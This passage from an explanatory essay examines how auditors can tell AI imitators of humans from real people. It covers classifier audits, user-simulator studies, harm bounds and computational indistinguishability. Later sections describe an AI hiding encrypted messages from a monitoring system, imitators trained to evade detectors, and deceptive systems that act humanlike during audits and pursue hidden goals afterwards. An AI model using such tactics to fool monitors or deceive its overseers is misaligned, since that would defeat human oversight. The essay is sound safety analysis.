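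An auditor who plants deviations in rollouts and then compares them with human episodes can make the same mistake. If the classifier could already recognise the imitator, it will appear to detect every planted deviation. The gap also suggests that faults may get harder to catch as imitators improve, because once an imitator's general style matches the human's, a classifier can tell them apart only by the fault itself, as in the first column.

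If every rollout has the fault and the AUC is 0.55, a Mann–Whitney test needs about 400 independent episodes from each side for 80% power. If only 10% of rollouts have the fault, the AUC falls to 0.505 and the test needs about 41,000 episodes from each side.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the share of faulty replays in larger sets. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing sets of control replays from sets that contain faulty ones. A value below 0.5 means the metric tended to give the faulty sets higher scores.

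| Fault and metric | 10% faulty | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring one agent, ranking of agents | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Approving broken work, mix of actions | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Stopping early, mix of actions | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The first row rises with the rate, as expected. The last row falls because the control simulator talks for longer than real users do, so cutting its sessions short makes its mix of actions more humanlike. A similar effect could explain the middle row. If the simulator normally approves work too rarely, a few undeserved approvals would bring it closer to real users, while approving everything would overshoot. A newly trained classifier has no preset direction that counts as better, but it too will be less able to detect a fault that cancels out another. An audit that detects a deviation at a high rate may therefore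 miss it entirely at a low rate.

Human reviewers did little better than the metrics. When they saw a control replay and a faulty one side by side, they identified the faulty one 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. Their accuracy ranged from 50% for users who stated all their requirements too early to 68% for users who switched language.

### How much a failed detection should change the auditor's mind

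Suppose the auditor gives a particular deviation a probability p before the audit. Let s be the audit's sensitivity to it and α the false-alarm rate. If the audit finds no difference, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability as

p(1 − s) / [ p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − α) ].

This assumes that the imitator matches the human if it doesn't have this deviation. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the results are:

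| Sensitivity | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 46% | 88% |
| 50% | 6% | 34% | 83% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 49% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

If an audit detects only 20% of planted deviations, finding none in the imitator is very weak evidence that none exist. Repeating the audit strengthens this evidence only if the misses are due to chance. If the classifier's inputs leave out the deviation, repeating the audit adds no evidence, because no run can detect it.

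The auditor usually doesn't know how common the deviation would be, so s has to be an average over the curve. Suppose the deviation is equally likely to occur in 10%, 1% or 0.1% of rollouts, and the audit's sensitivity at those rates is 99%, 60% and 6%. The average is 55%, so a failed detection lowers the probability that the deviation exists from 50% to 32%. Because a failed detection is much stronger evidence against a common deviation than a rare one, the chance that the deviation has the lowest rate, if it exists, rises from 33% to 70%.

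These probabilities apply only to deviations like the planted ones. The auditor can reasonably interpolate between brake delays of 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, but can't draw conclusions from late braking about driving to a different destination, and has no curve for differences that nobody thought to plant. Planted deviations may also be easier to find than the ones an imitator really has. Rabanser and colleagues note that it is trivial to construct changes that a given summary of the data hides completely, though they suspect that such changes are extremely rare unless someone is trying to evade detection. Adversarial imitation trains the imitator to evade a classifier. If the audit classifier misses some of the same kinds of difference as the training discriminator, the imitator's remaining differences will tend to be of those kinds, while deviations that the auditor plants by hand will not.

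## What audits of simulated people have found

Most audits of simulated people examine language models that write as social-media users, customers or people asking an AI assistant for help. Classifiers trained on a simulator's own output have so far detected it easily. Results near chance have come from human judges, language models not trained for the task, or classifiers trained on a different simulator.

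### Single replies and whole conversations

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models to reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit as particular users would. Each model received a description of the user's interests and style and wrote one sentence per post. The sample covered 250 users on X, 492 on Reddit and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky, with 20 replies for each. They then trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on equal numbers of human and generated replies. It was at least 85% accurate on held-out replies for every model and platform, so the total variation distance between human and generated replies was at least about 0.70.

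Part of the difference between the models' replies and people's may come from the instructions. The models had to write a single sentence, while people could write as much as they liked, and word count was among the most useful clues on Bluesky and Reddit. Other clues, such as how toxic the replies were, had more to do with behaviour. A model with 70 billion parameters was no more humanlike than the small ones, and models fine-tuned to follow instructions were easier to detect than base models.

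A whole conversation gives a classifier more evidence. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. The researchers built three kinds of simulated shopper from Google's Gemini models. One had only written instructions, one also saw three similar human conversations at each turn, and one was fine-tuned on the human conversations. A Gemini classifier trained on 80% of the human and simulated conversations was 99% accurate on the rest. A much simpler classifier using only single words and pairs of adjacent words was 92% accurate, so wording alone was enough to identify most of the simulated shoppers.

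This audit reused human conversations that the fine-tuned simulator had learned from. This normally makes an imitator look more humanlike than it is, so it can't explain the 99% result. Ordinary variation between people is also an unlikely explanation, because separate groups of participants behaved alike on the study's behavioural statistics. Testing whether the classifier can tell those groups apart would provide stronger evidence.

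### Whether a detector works on other simulators

Meshi and colleagues also trained classifiers on one simulator and tested them on another.

| Trained on | Tested on | Simulated conversations detected | Human conversations recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Prompted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted | Fine-tuned | 4.1% | 98.8% | 47.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 100% |
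| Fine-tuned | Prompted | 96.4% | 99.1% | 97.8% |

The prompted simulator had obvious faults that the fine-tuned one mostly lacked. A classifier that had learned only those faults labelled almost all of the fine-tuned simulator's output as human. An auditor who relied on it would have reported no difference between the simulator and people, even though a newly trained classifier could tell them apart perfectly.

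Some detectors work on systems they weren't trained on. *Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, 2026) uses eleven questions from research on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement. One question mentions the randomly drawn number 65, then asks what percentage of African countries are in the United Nations. Another asks how many committees of two people a group of ten can form. The classifier, a random forest, learns which combinations of answers are typical of people and which are typical of language models, regardless of whether the answers are right.

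Dgani and colleagues used data from 914 people, twelve language models and a system designed to pass as a human survey-taker. They left out one of the thirteen artificial systems at a time, trained the classifier on the other twelve and part of the human data, then tested it on the missing system and the remaining people. The average AUC was 0.993 and the lowest was 0.982. The AUC for the survey-taking system was 0.983. The average was also 0.993 when the classifier used only the three most informative questions.

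This detector may have generalised better than the one for prompted shoppers because the twelve models included three versions each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the training data often contained other versions of a model that had been left out. All twelve were also general-purpose models, whereas the fine-tuned shopper had learned from the people it imitated. An imitator trained on people's answers to the same eleven questions would be a harder test.

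The three-question result also suggests that an auditor who can choose the situations may not need long episodes. Three numbers or multiple-choice answers contain far less information than a shopping conversation, but people and language models answer these particular questions differently.

### Imitators that learn to avoid detection

Pagan and colleagues tried several ways of making their models harder to detect. Showing a model ten of the user's earlier replies lowered BERT's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning made some models harder to detect and others easier. Finally, each model wrote 20 replies to every post, and a random forest picked the one most likely to pass as human. This usually lowered BERT's accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points, even though the random forest was a different kind of classifier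 and used only simple features, such as word length and sentiment. Evading one classifier can therefore help an imitator evade another. Even with these changes, BERT was still 70% to 80% accurate, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.4 to 0.6.

As the models became harder to detect, their replies became less similar in meaning to what the users had actually written. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, the median similarity for the best combination of prompts and fine-tuning fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. Pagan and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between sounding human and saying what a human would say.

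But a better imitator can also score lower on this measure. Suppose 60% of replies to a post agree with it and 40% disagree. A model that always agrees will match the opinion in a real reply 60% of the time. A perfect imitator, which agrees 60% of the time, will match it only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Measuring the similarity between two people's replies to the same post would show how much of the decline is a real loss.

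In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator directly against a discriminator. The simulator, UserLM-2.0, plays a person asking an AI assistant for help. They first fine-tuned it on real conversations, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying the whole request, ending the conversation at the right point and passing as human. They retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on a mix of recent and older output.

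The evaluation used three detectors: a new classifier trained for each simulator, another trained on all the simulators together, and Pangram, an existing detector of AI-written text. The first three columns of the table give average scores, with 100 meaning fully human. The last column gives the share of conversations that at least one detector scored at 50 or above.

| | New classifier for this simulator | Classifier for all simulators | Pangram | Passed as human |
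|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with instructions only | 0.3 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 10.2% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% |
| Variant with no reward for realism | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0% |
| Variant with no reward for conveying the request or ending on time | 2.7 | 15.3 | 78.8 | 81.2% |
| Variant trained against a fixed discriminator | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3% |
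| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 100% |

Reinforcement learning made the simulator more humanlike according to Pangram, but much less humanlike according to the new classifiers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores of two distributions can't differ by more than their total variation distance. The score of 96.4 for real users is an average over all the simulator-specific classifiers. If the classifier for UserLM-2.0 gave real users about the same score, the distance between UserLM-2.0 and real users was at least 0.964 − 0.094 = 0.87. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.71 for the simulator before reinforcement learning.

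Gul and colleagues conclude that their method improved the simulator's task performance without sacrificing naturalness. The pass rate supports this, but a conversation passes if any one of the detectors gives it a high enough score, so the strictest detector can't make it fail on its own. An audit needs to count one reliable detection as a failure, after correcting for the number of classifiers. The variant with the highest pass rate, 81.2%, scored only 2.7 with its own classifier. An audit that used only Pangram would have ranked it the most humanlike simulator.

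The variant trained against a fixed discriminator did badly with all three detectors. It settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that the fixed discriminator labelled as human. Retraining the discriminator clearly helped, but even a new classifier with the same architecture as the training discriminator still found differences.

Optimisation made Pagan's models harder for a new classifier to detect but made UserLM-2.0 easier to detect. One possible reason for the difference is that choosing the best of 20 replies makes any particular reply at most 20 times as likely, so the output stays fairly close to the original model's. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, so it can concentrate the output on a small set of high-reward conversations that a new classifier can learn to recognise.

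All the classifiers in the table read only the user's messages. The real users had talked to different assistants from the one in the simulations, and when Gul and colleagues included the assistant's messages in earlier tests, the discriminator recognised simulated conversations perfectly. Some of the difference may still come from the assistant, because users respond to what it writes. However, the simulator talked to the same assistant before and after reinforcement learning, so the assistant is unlikely to explain the fall from 25.3 to 9.4. Meshi and colleagues avoided the problem by having people and simulators use the same shopping assistants.

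Simulators were also easier to detect on more complicated tasks, which usually take longer conversations. The next table shows the share of conversations that passed as human, by how many pieces of information the user had to convey.

| | 1 piece | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with instructions only | 36% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 96% | 74% | 58% | 38% |
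| UserLM-2.0 | 95% | 79% | 64% | 53% |
| Real users | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By this lenient measure, UserLM-2.0 would have seemed almost as humanlike as real users in an audit limited to the simplest requests. An audit should therefore include tasks as long and complicated as those the imitator will be used for.

### Human judges and other untrained judges

In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) report the result closest to chance. They trained a simulated customer on 8,040 real customer-service chats from a mobile app. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for ending with the same level of interest as the real customer and for showing a similar rise and fall in interest along the way, but not for evading a detector. For each of 500 customer profiles, annotators saw one real chat and one simulated chat and chose the one they thought was real. They were right 49.5% of the time, compared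 with 61.8% for a version of TRACER without reinforcement learning and over 98% for general language models.

With 500 independent pairs, a result of 49.5% is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 53%, so these annotators could hardly tell TRACER from real customers. But that limit applies only to the annotators. Chen and colleagues report no classifier trained to separate TRACER's chats from real ones, so nobody knows whether TRACER would pass the kind of audit that detected the other simulators.

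The version without reinforcement learning shows how much human judges can overlook. It left contact details in 12.2% of chats, compared with 51.2% for real customers. Suppose an annotator always chose the chat in which the customer left contact details, and guessed if both or neither did. If the 500 pairs were typical, this rule would be right

½ + ½ (0.512 − 0.122) = 69.5%

of the time, well above the annotators' 61.8%. It wouldn't work on the final TRACER, which left contact details in 50.5% of chats, but a trained classifier could find many other rules.

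The annotators' instructions may have made TRACER harder to recognise, because they described AI-written chats as having perfect grammar, too much information per message and excessive politeness. These clues work well for general language models, but a simulator trained on real chats learns to make typos and write short messages. Annotators noted a lack of human imperfections in 96.6% of Gemini's chats and only 3% of TRACER's. They did mark 27.2% of TRACER's chats as too cooperative, but without the same figure for real customers, it is unclear whether TRACER differs from them in this respect.

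A language model can also be a poor judge if it has no training for the task. Gemini recognised simulated shoppers with only 57% accuracy when it had instructions but no labelled examples, compared with 99% after fine-tuning. Gul and colleagues used a language model without task-specific training as the judge during reinforcement learning. The resulting simulators passed as human in 14.0% or 24.5% of conversations, depending on the judge's scoring method, compared with 42.0% for the variant with no reward for realism.

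Human judges are still useful for testing whether an imitator could deceive people. They are a weak test of whether it behaves like people, because they judge a few conversations one at a time and may never learn how common a behaviour is among real users. In the fruit-fly audit, two expert biologists also generally did worse than the classifiers at recognising simulated flies.

### Style scores and task outcomes

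Many evaluations of user simulators measure specific features, such as style or pacing, instead of training a classifier. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIMESIS* that a simulator can improve on one of these measures without improving on another. They compared their simulator, MIMESIS-9B, with other models on several benchmarks. RealUserSim measures how often the simulator's style matches the real user's in the same conversation. The style score for τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves customers, instead compares overall averages for features such as message length and politeness.

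| | Style match on RealUserSim | Style score on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| MIMESIS-9B | 89.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.5 | 48.1 |
| Osim-8B | 46.0 | 62.1 |

Osim-8B, another specially trained simulator, ranks last on the first measure but first on the second, although its τ-bench score is uncertain by about five points. The benchmarks use different conversations, which may explain part of the disagreement. Comparing averages can also be misleading, because a simulator that wrote half its messages far too short and half far too long could match people's average length exactly, but a classifier would detect it easily.

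Style scores and measures of detectability can also rank simulators differently. On a third benchmark, SimulatorArena, Phan and colleagues used Turing distance, which is lower when a simulator is closer to passing as human. MIMESIS-9B's distance was 3.6 points lower than that of Claude Opus 5, which they call the strongest of the other models. Osim-8B, which had the best style score on τ-bench, therefore apparently came behind both.

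The most important question for someone testing an AI agent with a simulator may be whether the agent does as well with simulated customers as with real ones. On τ-bench, one agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers but 82.4% to 84.4% when leading general-purpose models played the customer, a large overestimate. Success rates with MIMESIS-9B differed from those with real customers by an average of 6.9 percentage points across levels of difficulty, compared with 13.5 for Osim-8B, so MIMESIS-9B gave the more accurate test even though its style was less humanlike on this benchmark.

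A classifier's accuracy doesn't measure such consequences either. Unusual punctuation and an unusual willingness to accept wrong answers could be equally easy to detect, but only accepting wrong answers would make an agent look better than it is.

### Reactions to an unfamiliar assistant

Meshi and colleagues also tested whether their simulated shoppers react as people do to an assistant they have never encountered. The team had built two shopping assistants, a good one that was helpful and searched the catalogue well, and a bad one that misread keywords, went off on tangents and searched with incomplete product information. Each shopping task went to one of the two at random, with an 80% chance of the good one.

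People rated the bad assistant lower. Average satisfaction was 0.23 instead of 0.38, and average frustration was 0.16 instead of 0.06. They also accepted its recommendations about 11% less often, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then fine-tuned one simulator on human conversations with the good assistant only, and gave another retrieved examples of those conversations. When both shopped with the bad assistant, they showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The simulator that relied on instructions alone matched people less closely, even though those instructions included leaving if it became too annoyed. A simulator given retrieved conversations with the bad assistant only also adapted well to the good one. Meshi and colleagues had too little data from the bad assistant to try fine-tuning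 in this direction.

These results are encouraging, but the test covers only one kind of change, from a helpful assistant to an unhelpful one, and the training data of the underlying Gemini models probably included many descriptions of how people respond to bad service. The frustration scores for simulated shoppers come from a language model that rated their messages. Compared with participants' own ratings, this model's scores exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. Its ratings of individual conversations agreed only weakly with the participants' own, and other people who read the conversations did no better.

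The test also compared average behaviour, which is much easier for an imitator to match than it is to fool a classifier. A classifier could already recognise nearly all the simulated conversations, so its accuracy could barely rise when the assistant changed. To find out whether unfamiliar situations make an imitator easier to detect, researchers would need one that a newly trained classifier fails to detect in familiar situations.

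## Whether an undetected imitator stays humanlike

Suppose developers build an imitator that a newly trained classifier can't tell from people. Before relying on it, they need to know how much harm the undetected differences could do, and whether the result will still hold once the imitator is in use.

### From distance to harm

Let L(x) be the harm done in episode x, from 0 up to a largest possible harm M. The imitator's expected harm exceeds the human's by

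E_Q[L] − E_P[L] = Σ L(x) × (Q(x) − P(x)), summed over all episodes x.

Only episodes that are more probable from the imitator than from the human can raise this sum. Their total excess probability is the total variation distance, and none of them does more harm than M, so

E_Q[L] − E_P[L] ≤ M × TV(P, Q).

The two sides are equal if the extra episodes all do the greatest possible harm and the episodes they replace do none.

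For a household robot that can break at most $1,000 of crockery, a distance of 0.01 allows at most $10 of extra harm per episode. For an imitator that runs a power grid and could cause $10 billion of damage, the same distance allows up to $100 million per episode. Lowering that limit to $10 requires a distance of one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this takes about three billion clean rollouts, even if reviewers recognise every deviation.

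A more realistic audit might cover 10,000 rollouts and find nothing that a human wouldn't do. By the same rule, the deviation rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or about 300 deviations in a million uses.

| Uses | Expected deviations at 3 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | Almost 100% |

Three hundred deviations in a million episodes may be acceptable if each is a rude message. But if a single deviation could be catastrophic, the last column matters more, and a clean audit of 10,000 episodes gives little assurance beyond the first few hundred uses. To limit the expected total number of deviations to one, the audit has to include three times as many episodes as the imitator will ever run.

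An audit that measures only accuracy sets a much looser limit. With 10,000 held-out episodes and a measured accuracy of exactly 50%, the classifier's true accuracy could still be 50.8%. Even if no better classifier existed, the distance could then be 0.016, which allows about 16,000 deviations in a million uses.

Optimisation can put all the extra probability on the worst episodes, so assuming this is not necessarily too pessimistic. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues consider an agent trained to maximise a reward while staying within a fixed total variation distance of a trusted human's behaviour. They prove that the agent takes an action more often than the human only if that action maximises the reward. If the reward is flawed and the highest-scoring action is disastrous, the agent shifts as much probability to that action as the limit allows.

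They prefer to limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over the imitator's episodes x.

KL(Q‖P) is infinite if the imitator ever does something that the human never does, so any finite limit on it rules out such behavior. But training on human recordings reduces KL(P‖Q), which averages over the human's episodes. If an imitator copies the human except in 3 rollouts out of 10,000, when it does something no human would, KL(P‖Q) is only 0.0003, while KL(Q‖P) is infinite. An auditor can't measure KL(Q‖P) directly either, because a finite set of demonstrations can't show that the human's probability of doing something is exactly zero.

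### Outside the audited situations

All these limits apply to the situations in the audit. If a share w of the imitator's uses falls outside them, the distance over all uses can be as large as

w + (1 − w) × (the distance in audited situations).

With w at 1%, the unaudited situations alone allow up to 10,000 deviations in a million uses, compared with 300 from the audited ones.

Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect trouble there. They analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable explanation of the human's behaviour and favours simpler ones. In an unfamiliar situation, it lacks the evidence to rule out many things the human would never do, especially simple ones, so it must give them some probability. More training data doesn't solve this quickly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Their example is self-driving cars, which still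 meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Real neural networks aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, and they may extrapolate better or worse than one would. The simulated shoppers adapted sensibly to an unfamiliar assistant, so imitators can extrapolate well. But a classifier trained on familiar situations gives no information about which imitators will.

Using an imitator can also change the situations it encounters. Taylor and colleagues give the example of spammers, who rewrite their messages in response to the filters that catch them. If other drivers learn that a driving imitator always gives way, they may start cutting in front of it, which they didn't do to the human drivers in the demonstrations.

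Longer episodes raise a similar problem. Suppose a clean audit of 100-step episodes limits the deviation rate to 3 in 10,000 per episode, or about 3 in a million per step. If the rate per step stays constant, an episode of 10,000 steps has up to a 3% chance of containing a deviation. But the rate may not stay constant, because one mistake can lead to completely different events, as Cohen and colleagues note in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The audit also sets no limit on behaviour that begins only after step 100, such as losing track of a conversation once it no longer fits in a language model's memory.

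Updates can change an imitator a great deal even when they seem tightly restricted. Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, to write a teacher's side of a conversation, while a second copy wrote the student's. They used reinforcement learning to reward the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive, but limited its KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.) A limit of 10 nats still allows the model to always do something that it originally did in one conversation out of 22,000.

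The trained teacher often said nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which was a safe score, and silence from one speaker encouraged silence from the other. The teacher used much of its budget establishing this pattern in the first few turns. After that, the original model also predicted silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies rose with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about the same with 10. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's transcripts better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% with the 10-nat version.

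Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is talking. If they are right, the new model was within 10 nats of the original but more than 10 nats from the people it was meant to imitate. So a developer who updates an audited imitator can't rely on the old audit just because the update was small by this measure.

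A system that can tell an audit from ordinary use could behave like a human during the audit and differently afterwards, and more data from the audit would not reveal the difference.

### Differences that are too hard to compute

Even within the audited situations, some differences may be undetectable in practice. The clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer one that looks random. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests a generator that turns a 50-bit seed into 200 bits, calculating each output bit from five bits of the seed.

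The generator's output is very different from 200 truly random bits. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible strings but only 2⁵⁰ seeds, so the generator can produce at most 2⁵⁰ of them. Its output is always one of these strings, while truly random bits form one with probability at most 2⁵⁰/2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰, so the total variation distance is at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁵⁰. A perfect classifier would almost never make a mistake. Yet when Chen and colleagues trained four neural networks, with one to four hidden layers, to tell the two apart, none did better than guessing on new strings.

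If the seed has 50 bits, an auditor could still detect the generator without a neural network. Among 40 million of its outputs, there is at least an even chance that two are identical, which would practically never happen with truly random strings. The auditor could also try all 2⁵⁰ seeds, about a quadrillion. With a 256-bit seed, neither method is feasible, because the auditor would need about 10³⁸ outputs to expect a repeat and would have 2²⁵⁶ seeds to try.

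Cryptographers call two distributions computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell them apart noticeably better than chance. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the seed length, and its advantage over chance is noticeable unless it shrinks faster than one over every such power. Two distributions can satisfy this definition even when their total variation distance is almost 1.

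Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen with neural networks and continuous data as well as with strings of bits. They assume that secure pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a few seed bits. Under that assumption, for a wide range of target distributions, a small network can produce output that is far from the target but that no discriminator of practical size can tell apart from it. The discriminator may be much larger and deeper than the network, so an auditor with more computing power than the imitator can still miss the difference.

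The assumption could be false. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses had always been in the underlying mathematics, which shows that an efficient test can exist for years before anyone finds it. This gives auditors a reason to keep their recordings, so they can rerun old audits with new methods.

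Chen and colleagues think ordinary training is quite unlikely to produce the generator in their proof. They also suggest that if no efficient algorithm can tell an imitator's output from the real thing, the output should be good enough for any practical use, since practical uses also have to run efficiently.

The second point can give a better harm bound. If an efficient program can calculate the harm in a complete episode, that program can serve as a test. So if no efficient test can tell the imitator from the human, the imitator's expected harm can't be noticeably higher than the human's. For example, a driving imitator that is computationally indistinguishable from people can't crash noticeably more often than they do, provided the recordings show the crashes. The argument fails if the harm happens after the recorded episode, or if recognising it requires information that the auditor lacks.

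### Hidden messages and a different way to score

Taylor and colleagues describe a case in which the auditor lacks the information to detect a hidden message. System A produces pictures of cats, and system B checks that A isn't sending messages to a third system, C. In a picture with no hidden message, the lowest-order bits are random and have almost no visible effect. A can encrypt a message with C's public key, which anyone can use, and put the result in those bits. C can easily decrypt the message with its private key and act on it. B doesn't have that key, so it can't distinguish the encrypted message from the usual random bits, even if B is much more intelligent than A.

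Jessica Taylor discusses the same problem in Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, where a person supplies photographs of cat drawings and the imitator's versions contain hidden messages. Adversarial training doesn't reward the imitator for adding these messages, but it doesn't penalise the imitator either, because the discriminator can't detect them.

Her alternative is "retrodiction", in which the imitator assigns a probability to each possible answer instead of producing one answer for a discriminator to judge. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the human actually wrote. Language models already assign such probabilities to each piece of text, and the first phase of their training uses this score.

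Suppose the hidden messages occupy 200 bits of each picture. An honest imitator gives every pattern of those bits a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, so its score for them is always about −139. An imitator that always hides messages, and can produce only 2⁵⁰ of the patterns, gives nearly every real human picture a probability of zero, so its score is minus infinity. We can detect this without decoding any messages. The method works only if the imitator then draws its answers at random from the distribution it stated.

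Taylor lists the absence of a hidden-message problem as the method's advantage, but this holds only for frequent messages. An imitator that hides a message in 1% of its pictures and otherwise matches human behaviour still gives each human picture at least 99% of the correct probability. Its average score falls by only about 0.01, because the score measures KL(P‖Q), which rare additions to human behaviour barely increase.

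Arbital lists two disadvantages. First, a behaviour that is easy to imitate may be hard to assign probabilities to. Suppose a person answers each question by multiplying two large random primes. An imitator can easily do the same. But to give a particular number the right probability, it has to work out whether the number is a product of two large primes, which takes far more computation than multiplying.

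The second disadvantage is that the score doesn't show how good an imitator is in absolute terms. For an imitator with distribution Q,

average score = −H(P) − KL(P‖Q),

where H(P), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the human's answers are. Nobody knows H(P) for human conversation or driving, so a poor score may mean that the imitator is bad or that people are unpredictable. Taylor's example is a human who always solves Sudoku puzzles and an imitator that can't. A discriminator can check whether the solution is correct and identify the imitator immediately, but the score alone doesn't reveal that a perfect one was possible. An auditor can use both methods, since a classifier and a likelihood score miss different things.

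### The argument that a dangerous imitator would stand out

Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks otherwise. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone. Training pushes an advanced imitator towards resembling humans, so it will probably not do this.

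The historical premise that no one has ever taken control of humanity is weak evidence about what people would do with the opportunity, because no one has ever had it. If someone would seize power given the chance, a faithful copy of them would too. The premise about extinction doesn't have this problem, and it supports the narrower conclusion that a faithful copy of almost anyone would not let humanity die out.

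In this argument, the imitator is safe because its training succeeds, including in situations that no demonstration covers, so the argument also doesn't depend on an audit. The difference would be easy to recognise after the catastrophe, but an audit has to detect it beforehand, from episodes in which the imitator has no chance to take control.

The most direct challenge comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, whose argument Cohen and Hutter adapt to imitation learning. A neural network might develop an internal planner with its own goal. The planner would make the network imitate people well during training, so that it would be left unchanged and could pursue its goal later. In the recordings, this network would look the same as a true imitator.

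Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner would have to believe that it was running on a computer on Earth and that its choices in training affected what it could do later. They argue that nothing in its experience would support these beliefs, because each prediction ends before the next update and the planner never sees its output change the world. The imitator may know a great deal about computers and AI training from its data, but they argue that this is different from having a model of how its own computations affect the world.

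They also reply that some part of the network must still work out what the human would do. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's answer every time, which requires no planning. Training should therefore replace the planner with something simpler or more useful. They say this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's architecture and becomes more complicated when the same parameters do several jobs.

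The LessWrong post *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* argues that AI would be aligned if it were similar enough to people. It assumes that each person could have a machine copy that no combination of people and machines could statistically tell from the original, even with 10³⁰ computing operations. It then imagines replacing the world's leaders, and eventually everyone, with their copies. The post reasons that if any replacement noticeably changed what happened in the world, the rest of the world would have told the copy from the original, which contradicts the assumption. But small differences can add up. If each replacement shifts the distribution of outcomes by 0.0001, which might be too little to notice, 10,000 replacements could shift it completely.

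In the discussion of *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, a commenter objects that a test takes place before the subject's behaviour matters. Suppose a bank tests applicants to find trustworthy tellers, but has advertised the job on a forum for brilliant con artists. The con artists will pass by behaving like honest applicants, so passing is almost no evidence about who will steal later. Similarly, if a training method could have produced a system much more capable than a human, a test of humanlike behaviour can't distinguish a true imitator from a system hiding its capabilities.

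The post's author replies that indistinguishability is a mathematical criterion, like a building's centre of mass, and that any system which later behaves differently never met it. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who must decide now whether to rely on a system, because no audit can cover every future circumstance.

Bayes' theorem makes the objection more precise. Suppose a developer starts with the probabilities in the first column below. The audit has a 5% false-alarm rate and detects poor imitators 95% of the time. The hidden capable system behaves just like a human throughout.

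| | Before the audit | After a failed detection |
|---|---|---|
| Poor imitator | 60% | 7% |
| True imitator | 36% | 83% |
| Capable system behaving like a human | 4% | 9% |

The audit makes a poor imitator unlikely, as intended. But the true imitator is still nine times as likely as the capable system, and repeating the audit would not change that ratio. The probability of the capable system has also more than doubled.

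This objection matters only if the training method can produce a system that has abilities beyond the demonstrators', has a reason to hide them, and recognises when it is safe to stop hiding them. Cohen and Hutter say pure imitation learning is unlikely to produce such a system. The post's author similarly argues that training favours the simplest model that fits the human data, and that this model would have no hidden goals. The commenter is more concerned about developers using powerful training methods and then trying to reduce the resulting systems' abilities to human level.

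The disagreement is therefore mainly about how training works, and the developer's best evidence is the system's training history. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion excludes reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider far more dangerous. Developers who train an imitator further with reinforcement learning can't assume the argument still covers it, even if a new audit again finds no difference.
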